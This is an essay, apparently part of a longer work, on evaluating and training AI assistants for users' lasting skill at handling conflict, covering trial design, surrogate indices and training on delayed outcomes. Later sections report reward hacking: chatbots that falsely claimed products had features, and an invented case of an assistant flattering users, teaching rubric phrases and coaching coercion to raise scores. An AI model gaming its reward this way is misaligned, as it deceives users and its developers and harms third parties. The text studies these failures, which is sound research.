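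One event can precede another without causing it. Suppose Ruth learns in May that her closest friend will emigrate in the autumn. She starts talking to a chatbot in June and feels isolated in October. The surveys record chatbot use first and isolation second, although the friend's departure explains both. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as relocations and break-ups partly for this reason, but no list covers everything that makes people lonely.

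The same problem would arise with conflict. Someone who quarrels a lot has more to ask an assistant about, and an assistant that always sides with her might also cause quarrels. A panel study could find both that quarrels predict later use and that use predicts later quarrels. It could also find either pattern because her job had become more stressful.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, ran two surveys, about a year apart, of the same users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. In the second survey, intensive use was associated with lower well-being and less time spent with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues argue that the chatbots were replacing human company.

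That may be right, but they asked about time spent with people only in the second survey. Someone whose friends had drifted away during the year and who turned to Character.AI as a result would have given the same answers. They also detected no direct link between how intensively people used the service at the start and their well-being a year later, after allowing for well-being at the start and for later use (−0.03, p = 0.51). That link would have best fit the proposed order of events.

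Loneliness and well-being are very different from skill at handling conflict. A lonely person may rarely argue with anyone but still argue very fairly when she does.

### When everyone in the trial uses a chatbot

In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. According to Guingrich and Graziano, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended) and a form (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice). This random assignment means the trial can show whether speaking to ChatGPT affects people differently from typing to it, or whether personal conversations affect them differently from non-personal ones.

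The trial can't show how using ChatGPT compares with not using it, because everyone in the trial used it. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) makes this point too. Over the four weeks, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. ChatGPT might have caused both changes, but so might the time of year or answering questions about loneliness every week.

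In a month-long randomised trial, people who spent longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long each person used it, so heavy and light users may have differed in other ways that explain these results, as they could in a study with no randomisation.

Guingrich and Graziano compared people who used a chatbot with people who played word games. Both groups spent ten minutes a day alone, typing on a phone or computer, with an app that rewarded them for coming back, so screen time and daily routine could not have explained a difference between them. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. The chatbot group reported more desire for company after one week and after two, but not at the end.

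This result doesn't rule out a modest effect. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a d of about 0.45, more than twice the size of the effects Ibrahim and colleagues found with 1,364 people. The games may not have been entirely neutral either, since many people compare their Wordle scores with friends. No one observed a conflict in either trial. Guingrich and Graziano had participants rate their own social competence, but such self-ratings are weak evidence of how someone behaves in an argument with a flatmate.

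Even a group without AI can be a poor comparison. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, that group only filled in a survey at the start and another at the end, while the other participants had 12 chatbot conversations about personal dilemmas. Any difference between the groups could come from the chatbot or from spending 12 sessions thinking about dilemmas. Most of the trial's reported results compare one chatbot with another, which avoids this problem.

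### People who leave

Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but they can become different if people drop out. Suppose researchers give 100 people an assistant that has no effect and compare them with 100 others, and both groups would average 60 in a later argument. Twenty people in the assistant group, who would have averaged 50, find its questions irritating and quit. The remaining 80 average 62.5, which is 2.5 points above the comparison group. With a standard deviation of 15, that difference is a d of 0.17, nearly as large as the real effects researchers hope to find.

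Of the 1,182 people in Zhang and colleagues' first survey, only 439 answered the second a year later. Most of the loss occurred because nearly 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment website. But heavy chatbot users and people with higher well-being were also under-represented in the second survey. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intensive chatbot use at the start, and 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher well-being.

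Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by using people's answers to the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning for the second, then building those estimates into the analysis. The correction can account for what people said at the start, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't remove differences nobody measured, such as a marriage that ended between the two surveys.

Dropout distorts a comparison most when it differs between groups. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, one group gave up AI for two weeks and the comparison group gave it up for a single day, partly to keep dropout even. Two weeks after the trial ended, 76% of the two-week group answered a follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the comparison group. The two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. If the people missing from the comparison group mostly had busy social lives, their absence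 would explain part of that gap.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, dropout was 15.7% in the chatbot groups and 10% in the group without AI. These rates aren't directly comparable, because people with a chatbot had to complete 12 sessions and the others only two surveys. Researchers can reduce the number of people who miss the final test by paying participants to take it even if they stopped using the assistant in the first week. They should then analyze those participants in the group to which they were randomly assigned.

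### When the comparison group uses AI too

In a trial of AI advice on conflict, participants assigned to the group without it may well have ChatGPT on their phones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this is likely in online studies because anyone can get the tools.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that 31% of the people who were supposed to work without AI left the experiment's web page during the task. The researchers searched their writing for emojis, bullet points and stray pieces of chatbot conversation, and found likely AI use by 6% of the group. Sudden jumps in the length of the text suggested AI use by another 7%. Together, these signs suggest that 13% used AI during a single task, and the share would probably be higher over three months of quarrels.

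Researchers can't control whether Ruth opens an app, but they can let chance decide who gets the offer of one. They then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, including those who ignored it and those who found an assistant of their own. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison. It keeps the groups alike but dilutes the effect:

average effect = effect of using the assistant × (share who use it with the offer − share who use one without it)

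A smaller effect needs a bigger trial. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, with two groups of equal size, the formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If using the assistant has an effect of d = 0.20, researchers need 15.7 / 0.04, or about 393 people per group, as long as everyone offered the assistant uses it and nobody else does. The table covers cases where this condition doesn't hold.

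| Use it with the offer | Use one without the offer | Average effect (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 393 |
| 83% | 13% | 0.14 | about 800 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.06 | about 4,360 |
| 30% | 13% | 0.034 | about 13,580 |

The second row uses the 70-percentage-point gap in AI use from the productivity experiment. In the third row, only 30% of those offered the assistant use it, which multiplies the required sample size by 1 / 0.3², or about 11, compared with full take-up.

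Researchers can estimate the effect on actual users by dividing the average effect by the difference in use. In the third row, that is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20. This works only if the offer has no effect on people who ignore it, and the result applies only to people who used the assistant because of the offer. Dividing also enlarges the uncertainty, so it doesn't make up for a small sample. With 393 people per group, a margin of error of ±0.14 would become ±0.47.

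Researchers should therefore put a lot of effort into getting more people to use the assistant, for example with reminders, and into recording how much each person uses it. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests activity logs, browser extensions and screen recordings. In a study of conflict, a log that only counts conversations seems wiser, since few people would want researchers to read what they had typed about their partners, and those who agreed might type something different.

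A comparison group that uses some AI is sometimes appropriate. If Ruth already asks ChatGPT about everything, she can use a trial in which the comparison group carries on as usual to learn whether a specialized assistant for conflict would help her more.

### An argument has two sides

How well Ruth handles an argument depends partly on Callum. Even if she has learned to stay calm, coders may see her lose her temper when he has had a terrible week. If he has been getting advice from his own assistant since October, their quarrels may become gentler without her having learned anything.

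In a large trial, partners like these would be about equally common in both groups, so they would mostly add noise. Random assignment doesn't help in the same way when effects pass from one participant to another. Suppose a husband gets an assistant, his wife is in the comparison group, and he tells her what it says. If the assistant raises his score by 0.20 and hers by 0.08, the measured difference is 0.12. This would make the assistant look less effective than it is and raise the number of people needed per group from 393 to about 1,090.

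Researchers can avoid this by assigning both members of a couple to the same group. They then need somewhat more people than if everyone were unrelated, because partners' scores tend to be similar and the second score adds less information than the first:

people needed with couples = people needed otherwise × (1 + correlation between partners' scores)

With a correlation of 0.5, 393 people per group becomes 590, or 295 couples.

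Giving both partners an assistant could also reveal harm. If each assistant tells its user that the other person is at fault, the couple may become less able to settle disagreements, even though either assistant alone would have done little damage. But many people will, like Ruth, use an assistant when the other person doesn't. A trial could study them by adding a group of couples in which one randomly chosen partner gets the assistant. The other partner's scores would show whether one person's learning helps both of them or only helps that person win.

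The other partner's side also matters because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, people who give time and attention to an AI companion have less for their partners, relatives and friends. An assistant could leave Ruth content while her sister loses the long phone calls in which they used to sort things out.

### Later tests and people who don't know

To measure later competence, researchers should give participants an unaided test some weeks after the last session. Everyone has to take it under the same conditions, including people who never opened the app.

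Graders should not know who had the assistant. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying information, shuffling the material and using graders who have no other part in the study. If they are grading transcripts of arguments, remarks such as "my app says I should ask what you need" would also need to be removed.

It is harder to hide a participant's group from their partner. A wife who knows that her husband has spent three months with a conflict assistant may see improvement because she expects it, or may resent the app and see none. If both of them have the app, neither can give an unbiased report. A colleague, friend or sibling is less likely to know. Before the random draw, researchers could ask each participant to name such a person, someone they sometimes disagree with, and not to mention the app to them. At the end, researchers could ask these people to guess which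 group the participant had been in. If they did much better than chance, their ratings would deserve less trust.

Reports from colleagues, friends and siblings would also provide some evidence of transfer.

### Predicting next year from this month

Developers replace their models within months, so by the time a year-long trial finishes, few people may still be using the assistant it tested. Technology companies have a similar problem when they test product changes. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) examines how they deal with it. In that paper, a short-run effect typically means an effect after seven days or the length of an ordinary experiment. The simplest method multiplies the short-run effect on a measure by a conversion factor. For example, a company might assume that half of the gain lasts.

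Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a more careful method, which combines two sets of data. In a short trial, researchers learn how the treatment changes several early measures. In separate data on people whom someone has followed for longer, they learn how well those early measures predict the outcome of interest. The surrogate index is that prediction. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum:

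predicted later effect = (effect on early measure 1 × its weight) + (effect on early measure 2 × its weight)

Suppose that a month after people start using an assistant, they score 0.25 standard deviations higher than the comparison group in an argument with an actor, and their colleagues rate them 0.10 standard deviations higher. In the longer data, each standard deviation on the argument score predicts 0.4 standard deviations more competence a year later, and each standard deviation on colleagues' ratings predicts 0.2 more. The predicted effect on competence after a year is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.12 standard deviations.

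This equals the true effect only if three conditions hold. The comparison in the short trial must be fair, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must predict the later outcome in the same way in both sets of data, which is doubtful if the longer data come from students who answered a questionnaire before chatbots existed. And the treatment must affect the later outcome only through the early measures. Athey and colleagues call this last condition surrogacy. It means once researchers know someone's early scores and background, knowing whether she had the assistant would not help predict how she will be doing in a year.

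Surrogacy is the hardest condition to defend. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise children's later earnings through habits and social skills that test scores don't capture. An assistant could easily break the condition too. Two women might have the same good score after a month, one because she has always argued fairly and the other because she learned some useful phrases from an assistant two weeks ago. The first will probably still argue fairly next year, but the second may have forgotten the phrases. Weights based on women like the first would exaggerate how much the second had gained. The fading gains from couples' courses suggest this is a real danger.

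Other influences on the longer data can also mislead. People with easygoing families may score well after a month and after a year without the first result causing the second. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such influences leads to overestimates of long-term effects. In the worst case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the early measure and worsens the later outcome. This could happen if an assistant made Ruth's messages so smooth that she stopped having difficult conversations in person.

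The method has worked well in some other fields. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California for which they had nine years of records. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to predict the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of a direct estimate. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with actual revenue over 18 months, and after the first month the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect.

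But early measures suit jobs and revenue better than conflict, because the later outcome is nearly the same thing, recorded in the same way. For conflict, the early measure would be a few minutes of observed argument. A year and a half is also a long time to wait for an early measure of an AI assistant's effects.

Researchers can't check surrogacy when the data on the treatment and the data on the later outcome come from different people. They can check it in a trial that follows everyone to the end, by making the prediction first and then comparing it with the actual outcome.

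### A trial with 1,440 couples

A trial that combined these precautions could recruit couples who live together and have a recurring disagreement. Researchers would interview each partner privately and exclude couples where one was afraid of the other. The remaining participants would then keep a short diary for two weeks, and only couples who finished it would be randomly assigned to groups. Most people who were going to drop out early would do so before assignment, when their leaving couldn't distort the comparison between groups, although the results would then apply to fairly conscientious couples.

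Half of the couples would get an assistant for conflict on both partners' phones for three months. The others would get an app with the same design and reminders, but with word games instead of the assistant. Everyone could keep using any AI they already used. Both apps would count sessions without storing what people typed, and participants would report their use of other assistants each month.

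The apps would stop working after three months. The tests would take place before the draw, one month after the apps stopped, and a year after the draw.

| Test | Who takes part | Who scores it |
|---|---|---|
| A filmed ten-minute disagreement between the partners, without phones | Every couple | Coders who don't know the groups |
| An argument with an AI character over an unfamiliar dispute | Everyone, separately | An AI scorer, with coders checking a sample |
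| The same kind of argument with an actor | A random fifth | Coders who don't know the groups |
| A report on the latest real disagreement | A friend, relative or colleague of each participant | The person reporting, who has not been told the group |

The researchers would name one main result in advance, the difference in how the groups behave in the filmed disagreement a month after the apps stop. They would also report satisfaction and separations, but would not count a separation as a failure.

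Suppose that using the assistant has an effect of 0.20, that 70% of people with the conflict assistant use it, and that 10% of the others use some assistant for the same purpose. The average effect is 0.20 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.12, which requires 1,090 people per group. Allowing for the similarity between partners raises this to 1,635. Adjusting for people's scores from before the draw removes some of the ordinary differences between them. If earlier and later scores correlate at 0.5, this adjustment reduces the number by a quarter, to about 1,230 people, or 615 couples. If 15% of couples drop out, the researchers need to start with about 720 couples in each group.

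That is far larger than any existing trial of AI and conflict, and each round of filming would produce 240 hours of arguments. But Supporting Healthy Marriage had more than four times as many couples, and interviewers filmed many of them at home.

The test at one year could also check the surrogate index. Researchers would use the comparison couples to estimate how scores one month after the apps stop predict scores at one year, use that relationship to predict the assistant's effect at one year, and publish the prediction before the final round of filming. If the prediction held, a trial of the next model could stop eight months earlier. One success would not be enough to rely on, though, because the margin of error on the average effect would be about 0.08 either way, so the check would reveal only a large mistake. Athey and colleagues suggest that each field build a library of such checks,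 recording which early measures have matched the long-term effects of several different programmes.

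## Could later outcomes be used to train assistants?

A trial like the one with 1,440 couples would show whether an assistant had helped people, but it wouldn't change the assistant. Developers could also train the assistant on later outcomes, scoring replies higher if they leave users better at handling conflict.

### Adding skill to the objective

The simplest version adds one term to the score that preference training already uses:

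training reward = session reward + λ × (later unaided score − earlier unaided score)

The session reward is the rating a user gives the conversation, or the rating a reward model predicts. The unaided scores come from the same kind of test before and after a period of use, such as a filmed argument in which users have no phones and coders rate how they handle it. Both parts can be measured in standard deviations. The developers choose the weight λ (lambda), which is how much session rating they would give up for one unit of skill. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary preference training.

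Any improvement unrelated to the assistant is the same whichever reply Ruth gets, so it favours neither reply and only adds noise.

Suppose the assistant could either tell Ruth that Callum is taking advantage of her (reply A) or ask what she had said to him before Sunday (reply B). Reply A gets a session reward of 0.8 and would lower her later score by 0.1, while reply B gets 0.2 and would raise it by 0.1. If λ is the weight on the later score, the totals are 0.8 − 0.1λ for A and 0.2 + 0.1λ for B, so B scores higher only if λ is above 3. One chat seldom changes anyone much, so the session reward will almost always determine which reply scores higher unless λ is large. But a large λ also magnifies every error in the later scores.

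*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) uses a similar weight to train a maths tutor. The reward combines how often a simulated student solves the problem after the lesson with a rating of how well the tutor taught. The paper predicts that the tutor will give away many answers if the weight on teaching is zero. If the weight is very high, students may solve fewer problems but learn how to solve them.

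### One label or eight hundred people

A rater can compare two replies in a minute or two. Comparing two assistants by their effect on users' later competence takes months and nearly 400 users per group if the true difference is a d of 0.2. A modest dataset for preference training has ten thousand comparisons, and replacing each one with a trial of that size would take nearly eight million people.

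Developers could instead collect outcomes from individual users and average out the errors over many of them. But if one assistant is better than another by 0.2 standard deviations, a random user of the better one outscores a random user of the other only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

It is also unclear which conversation helped. Say Ruth has 40 conversations with the assistant during the autumn, with ten replies in each, and then stays calm at Christmas lunch. That gives one score for 400 replies. Perhaps a single question the assistant asked in October did all the good, and the other 399 replies did nothing or slight harm. If the replies shared a gain of 0.2 equally, each would contribute 0.0005, and detecting an effect that small would take about 63 million people per group. Training changes many similar replies at once, so it doesn't require testing each one separately,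 but it still requires identifying which kinds of reply helped.

By the time Ruth's score arrives, the developers may also have replaced the model she talked to.

In simpler tasks too, skill has been harder to improve than performance. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used records of AI-assisted decisions to train some systems to promote accurate decisions and others to promote learning. Accuracy was easier to improve, and people who used the systems trained for learning only sometimes learned significantly more.

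### Testing a simulated student

A simulated user can take an unaided test in seconds. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, used one to train maths tutors with a reward very close to the second term of the formula. The student was a small language model that made real mistakes in maths and did not change during training. It tried a problem 16 times, and the share it got right was its score before the lesson. The tutor then helped it with a similar problem. Afterwards the program replaced everything the tutor had written with "(hidden)", and the student tried the first problem another 16 times with only its own notes to look at. When the student improved, the gain was

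gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who went from 4 to 10 correct answers out of 16 would have a gain of (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement.

Rewarding the tutor for students' gains alone did not stop it from giving away solutions. Trained without extra rules, it did so in 61% of lessons, yet its students gained about as much (0.23) as those of a tutor that lost its reward whenever it gave away a solution or made a mistake (0.25). The penalized tutor still gave away the solution in 31% of lessons. The largest tutor also stopped asking students to work independently. Independent work usually helps over several problems, and each training episode contained only one. An assistant trained on single quarrels might likewise never learn to let Ruth handle conflict alone.

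In principle, the method would work for conflict. A simulated Ruth could argue with a character, discuss the quarrel with the assistant, and then argue about something else with the assistant's messages hidden. But a language model does not feel anger. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated student lacks the feelings and working memory of a human learner. It can use a lesson later only because its notes are still in its input.

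There is much less evidence about people, even in tutoring, where tests are easy to give. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and finds that studies seldom measure whether people learn, and even more rarely whether the learning transfers or lasts. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-month study in which high-school students in Taipei took a programming course with a chatbot tutor. For a randomly chosen half, an algorithm picked each practice problem to suit the student, while the others worked through a fixed sequence. Among the 770 students analyzed, those given tailored problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI.

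Before the exam, the algorithm updated its estimate of what the student knew after every problem, based partly on the student's chats with the tutor. It used that estimate to choose the next problem. Nobody has a comparable running estimate of how well someone handles conflict.

### Judging advice by simulated consequences

Simulation can also help the people or models who rate replies. A rater who reads reply A has to guess what will happen if Ruth follows it, and the reply may influence the guess, since a confident, sympathetic reply makes a good ending seem likely. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which evaluators see a plausible outcome before they rate the reply.

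In this method, a user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, and a second model simulates what happens next. An evaluator reads two such conversations with their simulated outcomes and picks the better one. The developers then train the assistant on these choices using standard methods. The simulated outcome depends on what the user did, not on how persuasive the assistant was, so training doesn't reward the assistant for raising false hopes.

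Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In the shopping task, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution and want the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot, but not the customer, could see the features of three televisions. A language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged them, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The measure of success, which Liang and colleagues call true utility, was −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

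Chatbots trained with ordinary feedback learned to say that products had features they lacked. One had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. Using a much weaker model, which simulated outcomes less accurately, still raised true utility to 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot right after their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and participants rated the chatbot again.

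| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The session ratings in the first row are nearly the same for the two chatbots, but the other rows show large differences. This is good evidence that simulated outcomes can correct a training signal when raters would otherwise have to guess.

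However, predicting how a quarrel will go is harder than checking whether a television has 8K resolution. The simulation would have to predict how Callum would react, using only what Ruth has told the assistant about him. If the simulated Callum gave in as easily as plain GPT-4 did in the Rehearsal study, advice to threaten him would appear very effective.

Hindsight also misses whatever the simulation leaves out. In one failed case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight named only a $950 model, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer learned that the dishwasher had the right racks, but not that a cheaper one existed. Similarly, an evaluator might see Callum accept Ruth's message without seeing that he would have offered to pay half if she had simply asked.

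Most importantly, the method judges how one decision turns out, whereas later competence concerns what Ruth does in other conflicts. Developers would also have to simulate the Christmas lunch, with a simulated Ruth who had learned as much from the autumn's chats as the real Ruth would. Researchers don't know enough about how people learn from such chats to simulate her accurately.

### Predicting the outcome from the conversation

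With participants' permission, researchers could keep the conversations from a long trial and train a reward model to predict from them how each person did in the later filmed argument. Developers could then use its predictions to score replies to people whose later conflicts are not studied. This would be a surrogate index based on conversations, and it would depend on the same doubtful conditions.

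The 1,440-couple trial would give an assistant to 1,440 people, so the reward model would have 1,440 noisy final scores to learn from. The model could also wrongly credit replies that discuss the other person's view, since the people who get them may be considerate people who would have done well later anyway. To avoid this, the assistant in the trial would sometimes have to choose at random between two kinds of reply.

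Another difficulty is that training changes the assistant's replies. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) describes a system that predicts users' next reaction with 75% accuracy. According to the paper, this accuracy may fall once developers use the predictions to change the replies, and a final test on people is still necessary.

The mental-health chatbot Ash is the closest thing to this in actual use. For Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, its developers trained a model to predict 39 things about what a user would do next. These included thanking the chatbot, reporting an insight, committing to a change and coming back within some number of days. They chose a weight for each and added up the results:

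value of a reply = (weight 1 × chance of behaviour 1) + (weight 2 × chance of behaviour 2) + …

They then trained Ash to prefer its own higher-valued replies. In simulated conversations, using only the predicted chance of a return visit had raised predicted retention by 0.78 percentage points. Using a sum of 26 signals raised it by 1.54 points. The distant outcome alone gave too little information about which reply was better, and more frequent signals made up for that.

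In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users per group, the new version raised the share of users who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points. Users also expressed more positive feelings and reported more insights in their chats. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether anyone became less depressed, because questionnaires are a burden and many people don't finish them. They argue that people have to come back to benefit, and that users who engage more with Ash tend to improve more. But users who are getting better for other reasons may also have more energy to chat.

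### What Pinterest rewards

Recommendation systems have faced delayed outcomes for longer and on a far larger scale. Pinterest, where people browse and save images, wants users to keep coming back for weeks. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain that return visits are too rare and come too late to train on directly, and are hard to trace to any one recommendation.

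Wang and colleagues therefore looked for early behaviour that predicts return visits. Among people who had used Pinterest on at most one day a week, about 4% then became active on at least three days a week for two weeks. Given one user who became a regular and one who did not, a model that used a single day's behaviour could pick out the regular 65% to 70% of the time. Saving images and following a trail from one image to related ones predicted regular use. Clicking on a lot of things also seemed to predict it, but no longer did once they allowed for how much each person had been shown.

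Pinterest now ranks images much as Ash ranks replies, by a weighted sum of predictions. Some are predictions of immediate actions and others are predictions of these "downstream rewards". In live tests lasting several weeks, rewarding deeper sessions raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and the number of weekly users by 0.1%. Pinterest can detect such small gains only because it has an enormous number of users and records their visits automatically, whereas a conflict assistant would need someone to film users' arguments.

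For one of the early signals, Wang and colleagues penalised images that people opened and left within a second. Overall results improved, but longer measurement showed that less regular users were becoming less active. A quick exit meant something different for these users, and the penalty worked better with a limit of half a second. A short chat about a quarrel is at least as ambiguous. Ruth might close the app because she has her answer or because the question annoyed her.

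Pinterest's system optimises return visits, which are not the same as benefit to users. Some of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed used AI less after it had helped them, and rewarding a conflict assistant for return visits would count them as failures.

### A mode for well-being

Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. If the coach disagreed with Ruth, it would briefly explain why in terms of her own goals, and she could overrule it.

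They suggest three kinds of training signal. The easiest to obtain is a score for single replies, based on features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting someone to consider another person's perspective. The next is a prediction of how a conversation will turn out, made by a model like the reward model above. The hardest to obtain is a comparison of whole series of conversations by whether people end up with more clarity or less regret. Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but after several weeks of it the person may have put off facing the truth, and no rating of a single reply would reveal that.

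Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that even the signal that is easiest to collect would need checking against later outcomes. In Supporting Healthy Marriage, for example, better communication did not explain why couples became happier.

Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode and can leave it, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. Some critics say that long-term outcomes are too noisy and private to measure. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a strong argument against complacency, but it doesn't show that training on a noisy measure of well-being would produce a better assistant. The people who would switch on a coach may also be those who already question themselves, while Ruth, at eleven at night,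 would probably pick the concierge.

### Train on the outcome, or audit with it?

Developers could instead keep later outcomes out of training and use them only to choose between finished models, or to check a model already in use. They would train two assistants with the usual training signals, give each to about 400 people, test everyone without AI a few months later, and keep the assistant whose users did better. They would not have to work out which of 400 replies had helped. Because the test results would not be used to train individual replies, the assistant would also have less opportunity to learn to raise the score without helping anyone.

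Meta's social chatbots show the value of a separate final check. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions that developers trained with reward models to be more engaging. They tested updates on randomly chosen users for a week. A reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, an unusually high share, but in the live test engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The live test also measured only engagement, and a week is far too short to show whether users handle conflict better.

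Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they used one reward in two ways. Using it to choose the best of several of the model's replies worked reasonably well. Training the model to maximise it made replies more than twice as long without adding much, and simulated users became less engaged.

If developers test five equally good assistants on 393 people each and pick the top scorer, luck will make it look about 0.06 standard deviations better than it is, on average. They should test the winner again on new people before they announce an improvement. Auditing also gives developers little idea of how to improve a model that fails.

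Auditing is still the better place to start. Anderson and colleagues also propose using follow-ups days or weeks later for evaluation first, then for training once researchers have validated them. It would be reasonable to move to training only after a reward model has correctly predicted the audit results of several assistants in advance.

### Whose consent?

When they signed up, Ash's users agreed that researchers could use their data with identifying details removed. The company assigned them to different versions of the chatbot under its ordinary terms of service. Many companies test products this way, but a test of whether an assistant damages people's relationships calls for fuller consent. Ruth should know that she may get a version that challenges her less or more than usual, and that someone will later ask about her quarrels. She should also be able to withdraw without losing access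 to the assistant.

Callum has not agreed to any of this, but the conversations may include details of his debts and drinking, as well as his messages to his girlfriend. Removing his name does little to protect him if people who know the flat could recognise him from the story. Developers could limit the problem by collecting full conversations only in trials where both people consent. They could ask everyone else one or two questions and delete the text of their conversations.

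Callum is also affected by what the assistant learns to do, since a reward based only on Ruth's success could teach it to help her frighten him. Anderson and colleagues want the objective to include limits on harm to other people. One such limit would give no credit for Ruth's progress if the people she argues with report more threats or contempt than before. But this requires asking Callum, who may not want to answer, and who will learn from the question that Ruth has been discussing him with an AI.

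Following up is risky for some users. A woman who has asked an assistant how to leave a violent husband could be in danger if he saw a notification two weeks later about how things were going with him. Follow-up questions should appear only when users open the app, and should not mention the conflict until they choose to answer.

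## How could a model raise the score without helping the user?

Even if developers had the funding and consent to train an assistant on how its users handle conflict months later, the score could rise without the users getting any better. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a school whose funding depends on exam results may spend the whole spring on past papers, which can raise the results without teaching students more of the subject.

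Researchers call it reward hacking when a model in training raises its score in a way its developers didn't intend. This can happen without the model planning it, because the model produces varied replies and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more common, whatever the reason they scored well.

### Cheap ways to raise each measure

Ruth's opinion of her own skill is the easiest measure to raise, because the assistant can end every chat by telling her how much she has improved since September. She may well believe it even if it isn't true, since novice counsellors in the CARE trial grew more confident while their empathy declined.

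An assistant can raise a user's score from an AI scorer by teaching the user a few sentences that suit almost any rubric, such as "I can see why that matters to you. What would work for both of us?" Vantage makes such sentences easy to find because, as Globerson and colleagues describe, it shows users their scores along with excerpts from their own conversation that justify them. This feedback is useful for practice, but it also lets people repeat the remarks that earned marks without learning when those remarks help.

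If the measure is how many quarrels Ruth records in a diary, the assistant can raise its score by advising her to let things drop or to move out. She would record no quarrel with her sister at Christmas if they had stopped speaking, even if she were no better at handling conflict.

If the score depends on how Callum acts or how he rates Ruth, the assistant could raise it by coaching her to pressure him. It could suggest that she bring up the favours he owes her and stop speaking to him until he pays. The quarrel would then end on her terms, and if researchers asked Callum to rate her, he might give her a high rating because it felt safer.

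Finally, the average rises if people who are doing badly stop taking the tests. In a trial, careful analysis can correct for this. But if developers train a model on the average, they reward it for any habit that drives away struggling users, such as answering them curtly.

This invented case combines the first three routes. The developers train on a weighted sum of three measures and never look at the fourth. All figures are gains in standard deviations over a comparison group after three months of use.

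| Measure | Weight in training | Assistant before this training | Assistant after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings of their own skill | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| AI scorer's mark in a typed argument | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Fewer quarrels in the diary | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| **Training score** | | **0.11** | **0.46** |
| Filmed argument without phones | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The new training score is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.46, about four times the old one. Users feel more skilled because the assistant keeps congratulating them, they have learned the right phrases for the typed argument, and they record fewer quarrels because they have stopped raising problems. But they do worse in the filmed argument than people who never had the assistant, because they have had three months' less practice at saying what is wrong.

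### What models learn from approval

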